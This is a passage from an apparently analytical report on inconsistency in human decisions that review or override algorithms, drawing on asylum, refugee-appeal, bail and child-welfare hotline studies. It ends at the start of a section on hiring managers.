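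A benefits office could use the method if reviewers stated the probability that each claimant was entitled to payment, instead of only confirming or overriding the automated decision. It would have to wait until the correct answers were known for many cases, since the tournament comparisons used between 87 and 191 questions. The office also couldn't use the method to identify its best reviewers, because the model treats everyone in a group as having the same expected information and noise. Satopää and colleagues hadn't yet made the technical advances needed to produce estimates for individuals.

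### Knowledge outside a linear rule

The lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik introduced in the 1950s, is better suited to a question that matters for overrides: whether people know anything that a simple formula leaves out. The researcher fits two formulas to the same recorded facts. One predicts the outcome, and the other predicts the person's judgement. Each is a weighted sum, like the formulas that imitated Goldberg's clinicians. The person's accuracy, measured as the correlation between judgements and outcomes, then splits into two parts:

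accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √((1 − Rₑ²)(1 − Rₛ²))

Rₑ is the correlation between the outcomes and their formula's predictions, so it is high when the recorded facts predict the outcomes well. Rₛ is the correlation between the judgements and their formula's predictions, so it is high when the person consistently follows a simple rule. G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions, which measures how well the person's rule matches the best one.

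C is the correlation between the errors of the outcome formula and the errors of the judgement formula. Suppose a letter makes a reviewer more favourable to a claimant than her usual rule predicts. If claimants with such letters are also entitled more often than the recorded facts suggest, C is positive. If her departures from the rule are random, C is about zero.

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combines lens model results from 78 papers, covering 259 tasks and almost 320,000 judgements. The 2008 published version covers 249 tasks. People's average accuracy was 0.55, but formulas that imitated their judgements would have reached 0.64. The average C, which measures knowledge outside the formulas, was only 0.05. In every group of tasks compared, people lost more accuracy through inconsistency than they gained through that knowledge.

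The average is low partly because of how researchers designed the tasks. Many experiments didn't report C, and Karelaia and Hogarth entered it as zero, which they considered reasonable given how the experimenters had generated the data. C averaged 0.13 when people had to find or infer the facts themselves and 0.03 when the experimenter supplied them. It averaged 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices. The conditions with the higher averages are closest to a reviewer's job, and these results suggest that experienced people who look for their own evidence do find some that the formula lacks.

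The gain is still small. Putting the averages for experts (G = 0.68, Rₑ = 0.74 and Rₛ = 0.83) into the equation gives about 0.42 for the rule and 0.06 for knowledge outside it, so that knowledge would account for about an eighth of the experts' accuracy. This is a rough estimate, because applying the equation to averages doesn't give the exact average result.

C can also be low when a reviewer has real insight, because her departures from her rule include occasion noise, which dilutes the correlation. It can be high for reasons that don't justify an override, since it reflects any relevant fact the researcher failed to record, even one the algorithm already uses. An office that wanted to evaluate overrides could replace the outcome formula with the algorithm's own score. C would then measure whether reviewers know something the algorithm doesn't.

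Satopää and colleagues note that the lens model requires researchers to know which facts people used, which is often impossible outside a laboratory. Their method needs only the forecasts and the outcomes. A benefits office has most of the facts in its database, so it could plausibly use either method, but both require finding out who was really entitled to payment.

### When outcomes are missing or late

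Supporters of noise audits can reply that it is often unrealistic to demand that judgments be checked against outcomes. Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, ask what outcome could reveal the quality of a magistrate's sentence or an instructor's grade. Where no such outcome exists, an organisation can measure only consistency.

Sometimes the decision itself prevents anyone from observing the outcome. If a judge detains a defendant, nobody learns whether he would have come back to court. Angelova and colleagues could observe misconduct only among the defendants whom judges released, and had to estimate the rest from the records of more lenient judges. A benefits office has the same difficulty. When a reviewer wrongly confirms a suspension, the office learns of the mistake only if the claimant challenges the decision, and claimants who do may not be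 typical.

Weiss and colleagues tested how well consistency can stand in for accuracy. Their index divides the variation in a person's answers across different cases by the variation when the same case is repeated. A reviewer who overrides at random scores badly because her answers to the same case vary. One who confirms everything gets no credit for being consistent, because she never distinguishes between cases.

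They tried the index on two tasks with known answers. Twenty students did mental arithmetic under time pressure, and twelve experienced golfers putted at a target from nine places. People's ranking by the index correlated with their ranking by accuracy at 0.46 in arithmetic and 0.68 in golf, so consistency was some guide to skill. These figures are imprecise because so few people took part, and both tasks are far simpler than judging a benefits claim.

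Comparing each person with the group's average answer worked better still and gave rankings that correlated highly with accuracy on both tasks. This result may not hold in an office where reviewers share a mistake. Weiss and colleagues give the example of people who all round numbers before multiplying them and so agree on a wrong answer. They describe a high score on their index as "necessary but not sufficient" for good work.

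Consistency can also be valuable in itself. Fischman observes that it lets people predict how officials will treat them and plan accordingly, even if the officials follow something other than the law. A claimant may value this predictability, though probably less than a correct decision.

An office that has no data on outcomes can usually obtain some. It could thoroughly investigate a random sample of flagged claims, using payslips, bank records and a call to the employer, and compare the results with what reviewers decided from the file. The sample would have to include suspensions that reviewers confirmed and nobody appealed, because the office would otherwise never see the mistakes among them. This would settle questions of fact but not judgements of hardship, for which the office may only be able to measure agreement.

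## Whether live caseloads can reveal inconsistency: the evidence from asylum

An office that logs its reviewers' decisions already knows how often each of them overrides the algorithm. Using those records instead of a noise audit would avoid taking reviewers away from their work. But each case normally goes to one reviewer, so the log almost never contains two decisions on the same case. Researchers who study asylum decisions have the same problem, and their methods show how much an office can learn from its log without an audit.

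Part of an asylum judge's work is similar to reviewing an algorithm's decisions. In the United States, a person can apply to a government asylum officer. If the officer turns down the claim and the applicant has no lawful immigration status, the case goes to an immigration judge, who may still grant asylum. A judge who does so departs from the officer's decision, much as a human reviewer departs from an algorithm's recommendation by overriding it.

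### Grant rates within one office

For *Refugee Roulette*, Ramji-Nogales and colleagues obtained government records from every level of the asylum system. The records included 133,000 decisions by 884 asylum officers over seven years, all on applicants from eleven countries, and 140,000 decisions by 225 immigration judges over four and a half years.

The most informative comparisons are between officials in the same office who decided claims from the same country. In one regional asylum office, officers' grant rates for Chinese applicants ranged from zero to 68 percent. Sixty percent of the officers had rates more than 50 percent above or below the regional average, which would mean below 20 or above 60 percent if the average were 40 percent. In the Miami immigration court, Colombian applicants had a 5 percent chance of winning before one judge and an 88 percent chance before another in the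 same building.

TRAC, a nonprofit that obtains court records and publishes a report on each judge, found that similar gaps persisted in the six years to August 2025. According to TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), grant rates ranged from 4.8 to 97.1 percent among judges in San Francisco and from 2.6 to 92.4 percent in New York. In each of Boston, Sacramento and Arlington, the highest and lowest judges' grant rates were about 85 percentage points apart.

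The gap between the highest and lowest rates is a crude measure because it tends to grow with the number of judges. TRAC's *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* (2024) makes this point about San Francisco, which had 50 judges with at least 100 decisions each. If 50 judges with identical standards each decided 100 claims, chance would typically put their highest and lowest rates about 20 points apart. Chance alone therefore can't explain San Francisco's gap of more than 90 points. The number of judges doesn't fully explain the differences between courts either, since El Paso and Tucson each had five judges but had gaps of 66 and 16 points, respectively.

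### Why assignment must be random

A difference between two reviewers' override rates is evidence about the reviewers only if they receive similar cases. Suppose two benefits reviewers would decide every claim identically, but one handles students and the other handles self-employed builders. If 10 percent of the flagged students and 30 percent of the flagged builders deserve an override, the reviewers' override rates will still differ by 20 points. Different caseloads can also hide real disagreement, because a strict reviewer whose queue is full of obvious errors may have the same override rate as a lenient colleague whose queue contains few.

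Random assignment solves this problem because, over enough cases, it gives each reviewer roughly the same mix of cases. A large difference in rates must then come from the reviewers. Cases are not randomly assigned between courts in different cities. As TRAC explains, applicants usually file near where they live, and people from one country often settle in the same places. Newly arrived Cubans have mostly gone to Florida, for example, while many Indians have gone to San Francisco and New York. Nationality is strongly related to the outcome of a claim.

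San Francisco's immigration court, which closed in 2026, had a reputation for favouring applicants. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *San Francisco immigration court shuts down after purge of judges* that almost 75 percent of its petitioners received some form of relief from 2019 to 2024, compared with 43 percent nationwide. These figures don't show whether its judges were more generous or its petitioners had stronger claims. Differences among San Francisco's own judges are better evidence of inconsistency, provided that the court assigned cases at random. The agency that runs the immigration courts says that they assign cases at random, but TRAC notes that some judges have specialised dockets with a different mix of cases.

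Judges may also have decided their cases at different times. TRAC's *Judge Shira M. Levine* (2026) reports that Levine, a San Francisco judge, denied relief in 2.0 percent of 1,187 claims between October 2021 and June 2026, when the court as a whole denied asylum 28.4 percent of the time. In the same edition, TRAC reports that another judge on that court denied 77.9 percent of 136 claims. Timing could explain some of the gap if the second judge decided most of those claims in a harsher period.

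In recent years, a judge's denial rate has depended heavily on when she decided her cases. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) followed 130 judges who decided cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026. Three-quarters of them denied a larger share of asylum cases in 2026 than in 2021, with an average increase of 33 percentage points. Over the last two of those years, 279 judges resigned or lost their jobs, so many of the judges now on the bench are new. A six-year denial rate therefore reflects both a judge's own standards and the policies and cases of the years when she sat.

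Fischman avoided most of these problems by using a narrow sample. His New York claims all came from Chinese applicants in a single year. He left out claims raised during deportation proceedings because many of those applicants were in detention and the court may not have assigned their cases at random. He also checked whether applicants of different nationalities were evenly distributed among the judges and found weak evidence that they weren't, possibly because some judges were busier at certain times of year. This was one reason he kept to a single nationality.

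Fischman counted claims that applicants had abandoned or withdrawn as refusals. TRAC's *Immigration Judge Reports Frequently Asked Questions* (2022) explains that its rates include only claims that a judge granted or denied. Applicants were more likely to give up when they drew a strict judge, so TRAC's method probably makes strict judges look a little more generous than Fischman's would. Even in Fischman's narrow sample, one judge granted 2 percent of claims and another granted 89 percent, with the rest spread fairly evenly in between.

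When cases aren't assigned randomly, researchers can adjust for recorded differences between caseloads. The US Government Accountability Office did this for 19 immigration courts. In 14 of them, applicants who had come forward on their own were still at least four times more likely to be granted asylum by the most generous judge than by the least generous. These adjustments can't account for anything the records leave out, such as how convincingly an applicant told her story.

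A benefits office that gives each claim to whoever is free comes close to random assignment, but it should check its log to see whether reviewers received claims with similar scores, of similar types and from the same months. If one reviewer works only evenings, or handles every letter in Polish, the office should compare her only with colleagues who had the same kind of work.

### The limits that two rates imply

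Even with perfect random assignment, override rates give only a range for how often two reviewers would disagree. Suppose reviewer A would override 10 of 100 cases and reviewer B would override 30 of the same 100. They would disagree on 20 cases if B's 30 included all of A's 10, and on 40 if their overrides didn't overlap. The inconsistency rate for this pair is therefore between 20 and 40 percent.

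When both rates are high, some overlap is unavoidable. If A overrides 70 cases and B overrides 80, at least 50 must be the same. It is then easier to count the confirmations, of which A has 30 and B has 20, so they disagree on 50 cases at most. Fischman gives the general rule for two people with rates *p* and *q*:

|*p* − *q*| ≤ disagreement ≤ the smaller of *p* + *q* and 2 − *p* − *q*

The table applies the rule to several pairs, assuming both members of each pair had the same mix of cases. The last row uses the only two judges in Batavia, New York, for whom TRAC published figures in 2024.

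| Pair | Rates | Least disagreement | Most disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical reviewers A and B | 10% and 30% overrides | 20% | 40% |
| Hypothetical reviewers with equal rates | 20% and 20% overrides | 0% | 40% |
| Asylum officers, Chinese applicants | 0% and 68% grants | 68% | 68% |
| Miami judges, Colombian applicants | 5% and 88% grants | 83% | 93% |
| Batavia judges, all applicants | 80.0% and 82.1% denials | 2.1% | 37.9% |

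When two judges' grant rates are far apart, an audit would add little to the estimate of how often they disagree. The two Miami judges would have decided more than four in five Colombian claims differently, whatever the details of those claims. The log provides very little information about disagreement when the rates are close. The Batavia judges have almost identical grant rates, but they may have disagreed on more than a third of their cases.

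Equal override rates are no evidence of consistency among reviewers. In Fischman's starkest example, two judges who each find for the plaintiff half the time could agree on every case or on none.

The true rate of disagreement can be anywhere between the limits. We can check it on the US Supreme Court, because all the justices normally vote on the same cases. From 2000 to 2009, Clarence Thomas voted in the liberal direction 29 percent of the time and Ruth Bader Ginsburg 62 percent. Those rates alone imply that they disagreed on between 33 and 91 percent of cases. Fischman counted their actual votes and found that they disagreed on 41 percent.

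That is fairly close to the lower limit, but the same may not be true elsewhere. Two people reach the lower limit only if they rank the cases in the same order and differ only in strictness, so that the lenient one grants everything the strict one grants and more. The federal judges in the Second Circuit sentencing study did not rank the cases in the same order.

### The limits for a whole office

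The same reasoning applies to a group. In the worked example, half of the reviewers override 10 percent of flagged cases and half override 30 percent. If they differ only in strictness, two reviewers from the same half never disagree, and two from different halves disagree on 20 percent of cases. Random pairs are split evenly between these two kinds, so the average rate of disagreement is 10 percent.

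Disagreement is greatest when the overrides are spread evenly across cases. Every case then has a 20 percent chance of an override, and two random reviewers disagree on 2 × 0.20 × 0.80, or 32 percent, of cases. Some individual pairs could disagree more often, but the average across all pairs can't be higher, because reviewers can't all be each other's opposites. If one reviewer overrides half the cases and another overrides the other half, a third reviewer must agree with at least one of them on some cases.

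The log therefore implies an inconsistency rate between 10 and 32 percent, and the audit found 24 percent. The log alone can't distinguish an office where reviewers rank the cases the same way and differ only over where to draw the line (10 percent) from one where their overrides share no signal and could carry almost no information on average (32 percent).

For the New York asylum judges, Fischman estimated an inconsistency rate between 28.8 and 51.7 percent. The upper figure is about the rate at which two coin tosses would differ. Even at the lower figure, more than a quarter of the claims would have had a different result before another randomly chosen judge. This is strong evidence of level noise, but the amount of pattern noise remains almost completely unknown.

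Wide limits also make it hard for a manager to tell whether a change has worked. Suppose the office persuades everyone to override close to 20 percent of cases. The limits move from 10–32 percent to 0–32 percent, and the manager may believe she has solved the problem. But if pattern and occasion noise stay the same, the true rate falls only from 24 to 22 percent. Fischman warns that the ranges before and after a reform will usually overlap, so they can't show whether inconsistency rose or fell.

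A high refusal rate narrows the range misleadingly, because a court can look consistent mainly by refusing nearly everyone. According to TRAC, immigration judges nationwide were granting asylum in only 5.5 percent of cases by June 2026. In a large court with that average, two randomly chosen judges could disagree on at most about 10 percent of claims, compared with 50 percent in a court that granted half. Yet the claims that one judge would grant could still hardly overlap with those that another would.

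### Sorting cases into types

An office can sometimes narrow the limits by calculating them separately for each type of case. This can help a lot with the accountants, who override only income errors, and the nurses, who override only medical ones. Each of them overrides 10 percent of cases, so from that rate alone, an accountant and a nurse could disagree on anything from none to 20 percent of cases.

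Now suppose that the algorithm flagged half of the claims over income and half over medical evidence, and that the log records the reason for each flag. The accountant overrides 20 percent of the income claims and none of the medical ones, while the nurse does the opposite. Because only one of them ever overrides claims of a given type, they must disagree on exactly 20 percent of each type, and so on 20 percent overall. The log is therefore enough to calculate the disagreement rate that an audit would find.

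Sorting by type of claim works here because that happens to be what the reviewers disagree about. If they disagreed about the tone of claimants' letters, which no database records, sorting by type wouldn't help. Fischman shows that dividing the cases never widens the limits but may leave them unchanged. Very small groups are also unreliable, because chance differences between the reviewers' rates will look like disagreement. Two reviewers who each override 20 percent of cases on average will typically differ by 4 or 5 percentage points over 100 cases, and by more over 25.

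### Using one judge to check another

Norris learned more from live decisions by studying a court where two judges consider the same claim in turn. The Federal Court of Canada hears appeals from people whom the Immigration and Refugee Board has refused refugee status. A screening judge decides whether the person has an arguable case. If so, usually a different judge holds a full hearing, where lawyers for both sides argue but introduce no new evidence. The court assigns judges almost at random at both stages.

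Suppose two screening judges receive a similar mix of claims, and each lets 12 of 100 claimants through to a hearing. Other judges then accept six of the first judge's 12 claimants and three of the second's. The two screening judges were equally lenient, so the first was better at picking claims that her colleagues would find strong. This comparison works even if the hearing judges make mistakes, as long as they are more likely to accept a strong claim than a weak one.

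Norris uses a similar comparison to assess the hearing judges. A strict screening judge lets through mostly strong claims, while a lenient one also lets through many weak ones. A hearing judge who can tell strong claims from weak ones will accept a much larger share of the claims from the strict screening judge than from the lenient one. A hearing judge who decides erratically will accept nearly the same share from each.

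These comparisons rank the judges, but Norris needs a statistical model to calculate how often they would disagree. In the model, every claim has a strength, which each judge perceives with some error. A judge approves a claim if the strength she perceives is above her own threshold. A lenient judge has a low threshold, and an inconsistent judge makes large errors. Norris then uses the model to estimate how two judges would decide the same claim at the same stage, which the records don't show.

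In the 2017 version of the paper, two judges who approve the same share of claimants disagree on 13.2 percent of them. That is a large share given how few claimants the judges approve. An equally strict colleague would reject 57.6 percent of an average judge's approvals. Together, these figures imply that judges approve roughly 11 or 12 percent of claimants. A colleague would therefore repeat about 42 percent of a judge's approvals, compared with the 11 or 12 percent expected by chance, which corresponds to a reliability of about 0.35.

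Override rates alone would have missed the disagreement between equally lenient judges. Fischman's lower limit on disagreement for such a pair is zero, but Norris finds a good deal of disagreement unrelated to leniency. Norris's estimate excludes level noise by design, so disagreement between two randomly chosen judges should be higher.

Norris estimates that if everyone had received a full hearing between 1995 and 2012, about 11,400 cases would have succeeded instead of 3,700. The other 7,700 or so failed at the screening stage, although a hearing judge would have accepted them. If the screening standard was too strict, consistent judges would still have rejected some of these cases, but Norris treats the loss largely as a failure to pick out the right claims.

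Judges became more consistent with experience. The improvement was greatest in their first year and continued more slowly for at least ten. Judges in their first five years were less consistent when their workload was heavy, but more experienced judges were not. Judges appointed after a 1988 reform were also more consistent. The reform let a committee of legal experts veto unqualified candidates, and fewer of the new judges had ties to the governing party.

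Norris also calculated the gains from assigning the court's judges differently. The court could have approved the same number of similarly qualified claimants with about 18 percent less work on refugee cases, saving at least $4.4 million in judges' salaries over the period. Alternatively, it could have approved 19 percent more claimants of the same quality with the same amount of work. These figures are projections from the model, and the court has not tested them.

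The reliability of the estimates depends mainly on whether all claims can be ranked on one scale of strength. Suppose one judge is most receptive to claims of religious persecution and another to claims of political persecution. The model would treat this stable difference as error by both judges. Norris has suggestive evidence that judges mostly misperceive individual claims rather than hold different views of the law, but his method can't separate pattern noise from occasion noise, as an audit can by repeating a case. His estimates of judges' consistency and leniency do match what refugee lawyers said about the judges in a survey, which is reassuring.

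A benefits office could use this method if a supervisor must approve every override. It would assign supervisors at random and compare reviewers who override equally often. If supervisors approve 80 percent of one reviewer's overrides and 50 percent of another's, the first reviewer's overrides depend more on things that others also see in the file. The comparison fails if supervisors approve whatever they receive, or if they know and trust particular reviewers. It also doesn't directly measure consistency in confirmations, because supervisors don't see them.

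### Paper files against live cases

One clear advantage of live records over an audit is that the decisions were real. Fischman lists several reasons why researchers distrust surveys that ask judges how they would decide a written case. The files are simpler than real ones, no lawyers argue for either side, and the judge doesn't have to write an opinion justifying her decision. Nobody will go to prison or be deported because of her answer. Some judges may also refuse to take part, especially if they think the results could support a reform they oppose.

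These differences could make an audit either overstate or understate noise. People who know that nothing depends on their answers may read carelessly, which adds occasion noise. Without lawyers to point out the decisive fact, judges may also miss it more often. But a simplified file leaves out details that might have divided the judges, and in real cases a good lawyer on one side may sway some judges more than others.

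The objections apply less strongly to a benefits office. Its reviewers normally decide from a file, with no lawyers present and no long opinion to write, and an audit can use complete copies of real files. But decisions in an audit still have no consequences, and reviewers can't phone the claimant. Norris's results also count against the idea that disagreement is mainly a product of artificial cases, since the judges he studied were deciding real appeals with a great deal at stake. However, his results don't establish that any particular audit measures the amount of disagreement accurately.

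An office can check its audit results against its log of live cases. In the worked example, live override rates imply an inconsistency rate of at least 10 percent. If the audit had found only 4 percent, and live cases had been assigned to reviewers at random, either the reviewers must have behaved differently in the audit or the sample must have been unusual. The office can also compare each reviewer's override rate in the audit with their live rate. A reviewer who overrides 30 percent of live cases but 10 percent of audit files is probably treating the audit as a test.

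Fischman considers sentencing councils a more credible source than surveys. In a sentencing council, several judges independently write down a recommended sentence for the same live case before discussing it. He is more cautious about appeal courts, where several judges also decide together. They discuss cases before voting and may prefer to reach a consensus, so their votes aren't independent. Appealed cases may also differ from the rest.

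A benefits office could copy the sentencing council by sending each claim in a random sample of live claims to two reviewers, without telling them that a colleague has the same claim. Both could phone the claimant, and both would know that their decision might count. A third person would settle any disagreement. If the office sampled 400 claims and found an inconsistency rate of 24 percent, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 4 percentage points. The office would pay for 400 extra reviews, and some claimants would get two phone calls. It would still need a separate exercise with repeated files to measure occasion noise, because no reviewer can decide the same live claim twice without realizing it.

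## Whether inconsistent overrides still predict outcomes

Fischman and Norris could estimate how often judges would disagree about a refugee's claim, but no later event shows whether the refugee deserved protection. Bail decisions are easier to check because courts record whether a defendant released before trial returns to court and whether they are arrested again. If an algorithm has scored the same defendants, researchers can test whether judges who overrode it got better results.

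The most detailed study of this kind, by Angelova and colleagues, covers 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of a new arrest and one for the risk of missing court. It recommended detention for anyone who scored 6 for new arrests, about 16 percent of defendants. The judges overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of those to detain, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), NBER's summary of its working paper.

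By law, these judges could consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ended, so a judge couldn't defend a surprising decision by citing a different goal, as a sentencing judge could. The judges usually decided before the hearing, from a short written report, so their work resembled a review of paper files. The report contained everything the algorithm used and some facts it didn't use, such as whether the defendant was homeless.

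### Comparing a judge with the algorithm at the same release rate

A lenient judge releases riskier people than a strict one, so more of the people she releases will usually commit misconduct, even if she assesses every case perfectly. Angelova and colleagues account for this by estimating how the algorithm would have performed if it had released the same share of defendants as she did.

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 13 of the 80 commit misconduct, a rate of 16.3 percent. If the algorithm released the 80 defendants with the lowest scores and 11 of them committed misconduct, its rate would be 13.8 percent, 2.5 percentage points lower than the judge's. A judge who overrides the algorithm only because she prefers a different release rate would release the same 80 people as the algorithm does at that rate, so the two misconduct rates would be equal. Any difference must come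 from ranking the defendants in a different order.

The judge will have detained some of the 80 defendants the algorithm would release, and nobody knows how those she detained would have behaved if released. Their behavior can be estimated because people arrested at the same time and place were assigned to judges almost at random, so each judge's low-scoring defendants had about the same average risk. If one judge released all of hers, their misconduct rate would be a fair estimate for every judge's low-scoring defendants, including those whom stricter judges detained.

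Not every judge releases all low-scoring defendants, so Angelova and colleagues plot each judge on a graph, with the share of these defendants she released on one axis and the misconduct rate among those released on the other. They fit a straight line through the points and extend it to a release rate of 100 percent. Many judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the line doesn't have to extend far. It gives a misconduct rate of 13.8 percent for the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing and 14.7 percent for all defendants. The researchers repeat this for other score cut-offs to get the algorithm's misconduct rate at every release rate that the judges chose.

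Without random assignment, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0 to 98 percent. Those bounds come from assuming the best about every detained defendant, and then the worst.

### How the bail judges did

On average, defendants released by the judges had a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points (about 15 percent) higher than the algorithm would have produced at the same release rate. The researchers estimate that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 percent did better. They also estimate that 69 percent did worse than if they had released the same number of defendants at random.

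Angelova and colleagues published the study in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025. In that version's abstract, they again report that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 percent did better, and that most made overrides no better than random. The more exact figures of 2.4 points and 69 percent come from the 2023 working paper.

The judges' poor showing against random release is partly a result of how little the algorithm improved on chance. Releasing everyone it recommended for release would give a misconduct rate of 13.8 percent, against 14.7 percent for the same number of people chosen at random. At that release rate, a judge who does one percentage point worse than the algorithm does slightly worse than random selection. The 69 percent figure also has a margin of error of about 28 points either way, compared with about 12 points for the 90 percent figure.

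Angelova and colleagues add that the city could have lowered its misconduct rate among released defendants, which was 15.9 percent, by releasing everybody. However, more people would have committed misconduct. The judges released 83 percent of defendants, so about 13 in every 100 defendants committed misconduct, compared with about 15 if the judges had released everyone.

The main result holds under other assumptions. Some judges might care more about violent crime than about missed court dates, but when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm. When they split defendants by race, age, education level and type of charge, the share was never below 74 percent. Chance doesn't explain the differences between judges. Judges who seemed one point worse than the algorithm in their earlier cases were, on average,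 0.69 points worse in their later cases.

### Good and bad overrides that look alike

Judges in this city who did well overrode the algorithm about as often as judges who did badly, so a manager couldn't have used override rates to find the judges whose overrides helped.

The estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify the best ones, so the researchers divided the judges into two groups. They called a judge "low-skill" if she was at least 90 percent likely to be worse than the algorithm, and "high-skill" otherwise. The high-skill group therefore included judges who were probably somewhat worse than the algorithm. Even so, its misconduct rate was 1.5 points below the algorithm's on average, while the low-skill group's was 3.5 points above it.

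The two groups had almost identical release rates at every level of risk, and both rates fell equally sharply at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detention. The groups also responded similarly to the recorded facts that the algorithm used, none of which had a significantly different effect on their decisions. For example, both groups were 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release a defendant who was on probation or parole than one with the same risk score who was not.

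Years of experience, political affiliation and a law degree didn't distinguish the groups either. Only a background in police work did, with former officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group. With only 62 judges, the researchers could easily have missed modest differences in background. The similar treatment of defendants is stronger evidence because it rests on thousands of decisions.

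A benefits office should be careful about judging reviewers from its log. Two reviewers may each override 20 percent of claims, with the same mix of scores and claim types, while one corrects mistakes and the other introduces them. The office could tell them apart only if the log also recorded who was really entitled to payment.

### Private information and reactions to other cases

To find out what did separate the groups, Angelova and colleagues built a formula for each group that predicted its decisions from the facts the algorithm used, much as Goldberg had done with his clinicians. The two formulas would have produced nearly the same misconduct rate, slightly above the algorithm's. But the high-skill judges' actual decisions led to less misconduct than their formula would have, while the low-skill judges' decisions led to more.

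The low-skill judges trailed the algorithm by 3.5 points, and only 0.7 of those points came from their predictable use of recorded facts. Adding other facts from the written report, such as homelessness, to the formula raised this to 1.0. The other 2.5 points came from departures the formula couldn't predict. Each formula describes a whole group, so a departure could be one judge's lasting habit, a passing mood or an attempt to use something unusual in the report.

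This agrees with Goldberg's finding for most judges, but not all. On average, the high-skill judges' departures improved on the formula, presumably because these judges noticed facts that mattered. Averaging over all 62 judges would have hidden this improvement.

High-skill and low-skill judges treated some of their private information differently. Low-skill judges were less likely to release defendants who had no telephone number, although that is a weak predictor of misconduct. They were more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult, even though that charge does predict misconduct. In a survey of 28 of the judges, low-skill judges gave more weight to race when deciding whether to require money bail, while high-skill judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and the defendant's finances.

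High-skill judges may have prevented misconduct as well as predicted it. They were 9 percentage points more likely to attach drug or alcohol conditions to a release, and 13 points more likely to require supervision. If treatment or supervision kept some defendants out of trouble, these judges would have had low misconduct rates even without being better at choosing whom to release. Angelova and colleagues recognise that such conditions might explain some of the difference. If so, the measure of skill reflects both how well a judge predicted misconduct and how well the conditions she set prevented it.

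The clearest sign of noise was the judges' reaction to another defendant's arrest for a violent offence. Their release rates fell by 5.4 points over the next four shifts, and then recovered. Low-skill judges accounted for the whole effect: their release rates fell by 5.6 points, while those of high-skill judges barely changed. Release rates fell by about 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than 1 point for white defendants. The misconduct rate hardly changed, which suggests that the judges were not detaining especially risky people, although the estimate of that change is imprecise.

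A change in a judge's decisions in reaction to a recent hearing about a violent crime is occasion noise, so judges who decide the same file differently when they see it again might be the ones whose overrides do harm. But an audit that uses written files could easily miss this reaction, because the judges in it haven't just come from such a hearing.

### Whether another judge would have released the same people

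Each defendant had only one judge, so the study can't show whether a second judge would have repeated a particular override. The outcomes do reveal some disagreement that release rates alone would hide. Suppose two judges would each release 80 of the same 100 defendants, but 10 of those released by the first judge would commit misconduct, compared with 14 of those released by the second. The second judge must release at least four people who would commit misconduct and whom the first would detain. Since both release 80, she must also detain at least four people the first would release. They therefore disagree on at least eight defendants, whereas Fischman's lower limit for two judges with equal release rates is zero.

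Bail judges with similar release rates had different rates of misconduct among the defendants they released. The rate for a judge at the 90th percentile was 6.6 points higher than for one at the 10th, although chance probably explains some of this gap. Unless chance and the conditions judges attached to release explain the whole gap, equally lenient judges must have been releasing different kinds of defendants. This shows some inconsistency, but not how much, because two judges can also disagree about which defendants to release and still have the same misconduct rates.

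The judges could have predicted poorly even if they mostly agreed, since reliability sets only an upper limit on accuracy. High-skill judges might also have disagreed about which decisions to override. One might have been good at recognising drug problems and another at recognising mental illness, as in the office of accountants and nurses.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

The bail study compares judges with an algorithm that was working as intended. A fault in another system let researchers see what people do when the algorithm is wrong.

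In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers take calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide which to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20, using records such as past contact with welfare services. When the score for the risk that a child will have to leave home is 18 or more, the screen shows a flag, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

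The county later discovered that the software had been miscalculating some of the inputs to its scores, mostly because database searches wrongly returned zeros. The errors were often small, and the county could recalculate the scores and compare them with the ones workers had seen. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong. Workers investigated about 30 percent of the cases with the lowest displayed scores, which they would probably not have done if they had relied only on those scores.

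Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova extended the analysis in a later paper with almost the same title. They compared 12,680 cases from before the tool's introduction with 10,946 from after it, leaving out cases in which workers had no choice. The workers paid attention to the tool. After its introduction, the share of the highest-risk cases they investigated rose from 65 to 77 percent, while the share for other cases fell from 61 to 49 percent.

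The researchers then compared cases that had the same correct score, controlling for the type of allegation, the month and the individual worker. When the screen showed too low a score, the odds of an investigation were about 70 percent higher than when it showed the correct one. Workers who deferred to the screen would have investigated these cases less often. When a highest-risk case was missing the flag it should have had, the score shown was usually too low as well, but workers investigated these cases about as often as those where the flag appeared.

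Oddly, an error in the score was associated with a higher chance of investigation, probably because the fault didn't affect cases at random. Among cases that workers decided to investigate, the odds that the county would offer the family services or reopen an earlier case were almost three times as high when the score was too low. These families seem to have been at greater risk than even their correct scores suggested, and the workers apparently noticed. The study is therefore good evidence against blind deference, but it can't measure exactly how skilled the workers were at spotting the software's errors.

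Workers may have done less well when the software exaggerated the risk. In 41 cases the screen wrongly showed a flag, and workers investigated these more often than similar cases without one. Fewer of these investigations seem to have led to services, which would suggest that the flag misled workers. With so few cases, the difference could be due to chance.

Outcomes are available only for the cases workers chose to investigate, so the study can't show how many children they wrongly passed over. The outcome is also another official's decision, made after a home visit, so it is more like a better-informed second opinion than a correct answer.

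No two workers took the same call, so nobody knows whether a colleague would have overridden the same scores. There is some reason to expect it, because workers could still see the correct records in the county's database when the tool was using zeros, as Fogliato and colleagues point out. Anyone who opened a family's file could have found the history that the score had missed. A second worker should be more likely to repeat an override that corrects a factual error than one that depends on how worried a caller sounded. However, many of these workers had learned to read the records before the tool existed, and newer staff might not check them as carefully.

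### Hiring managers

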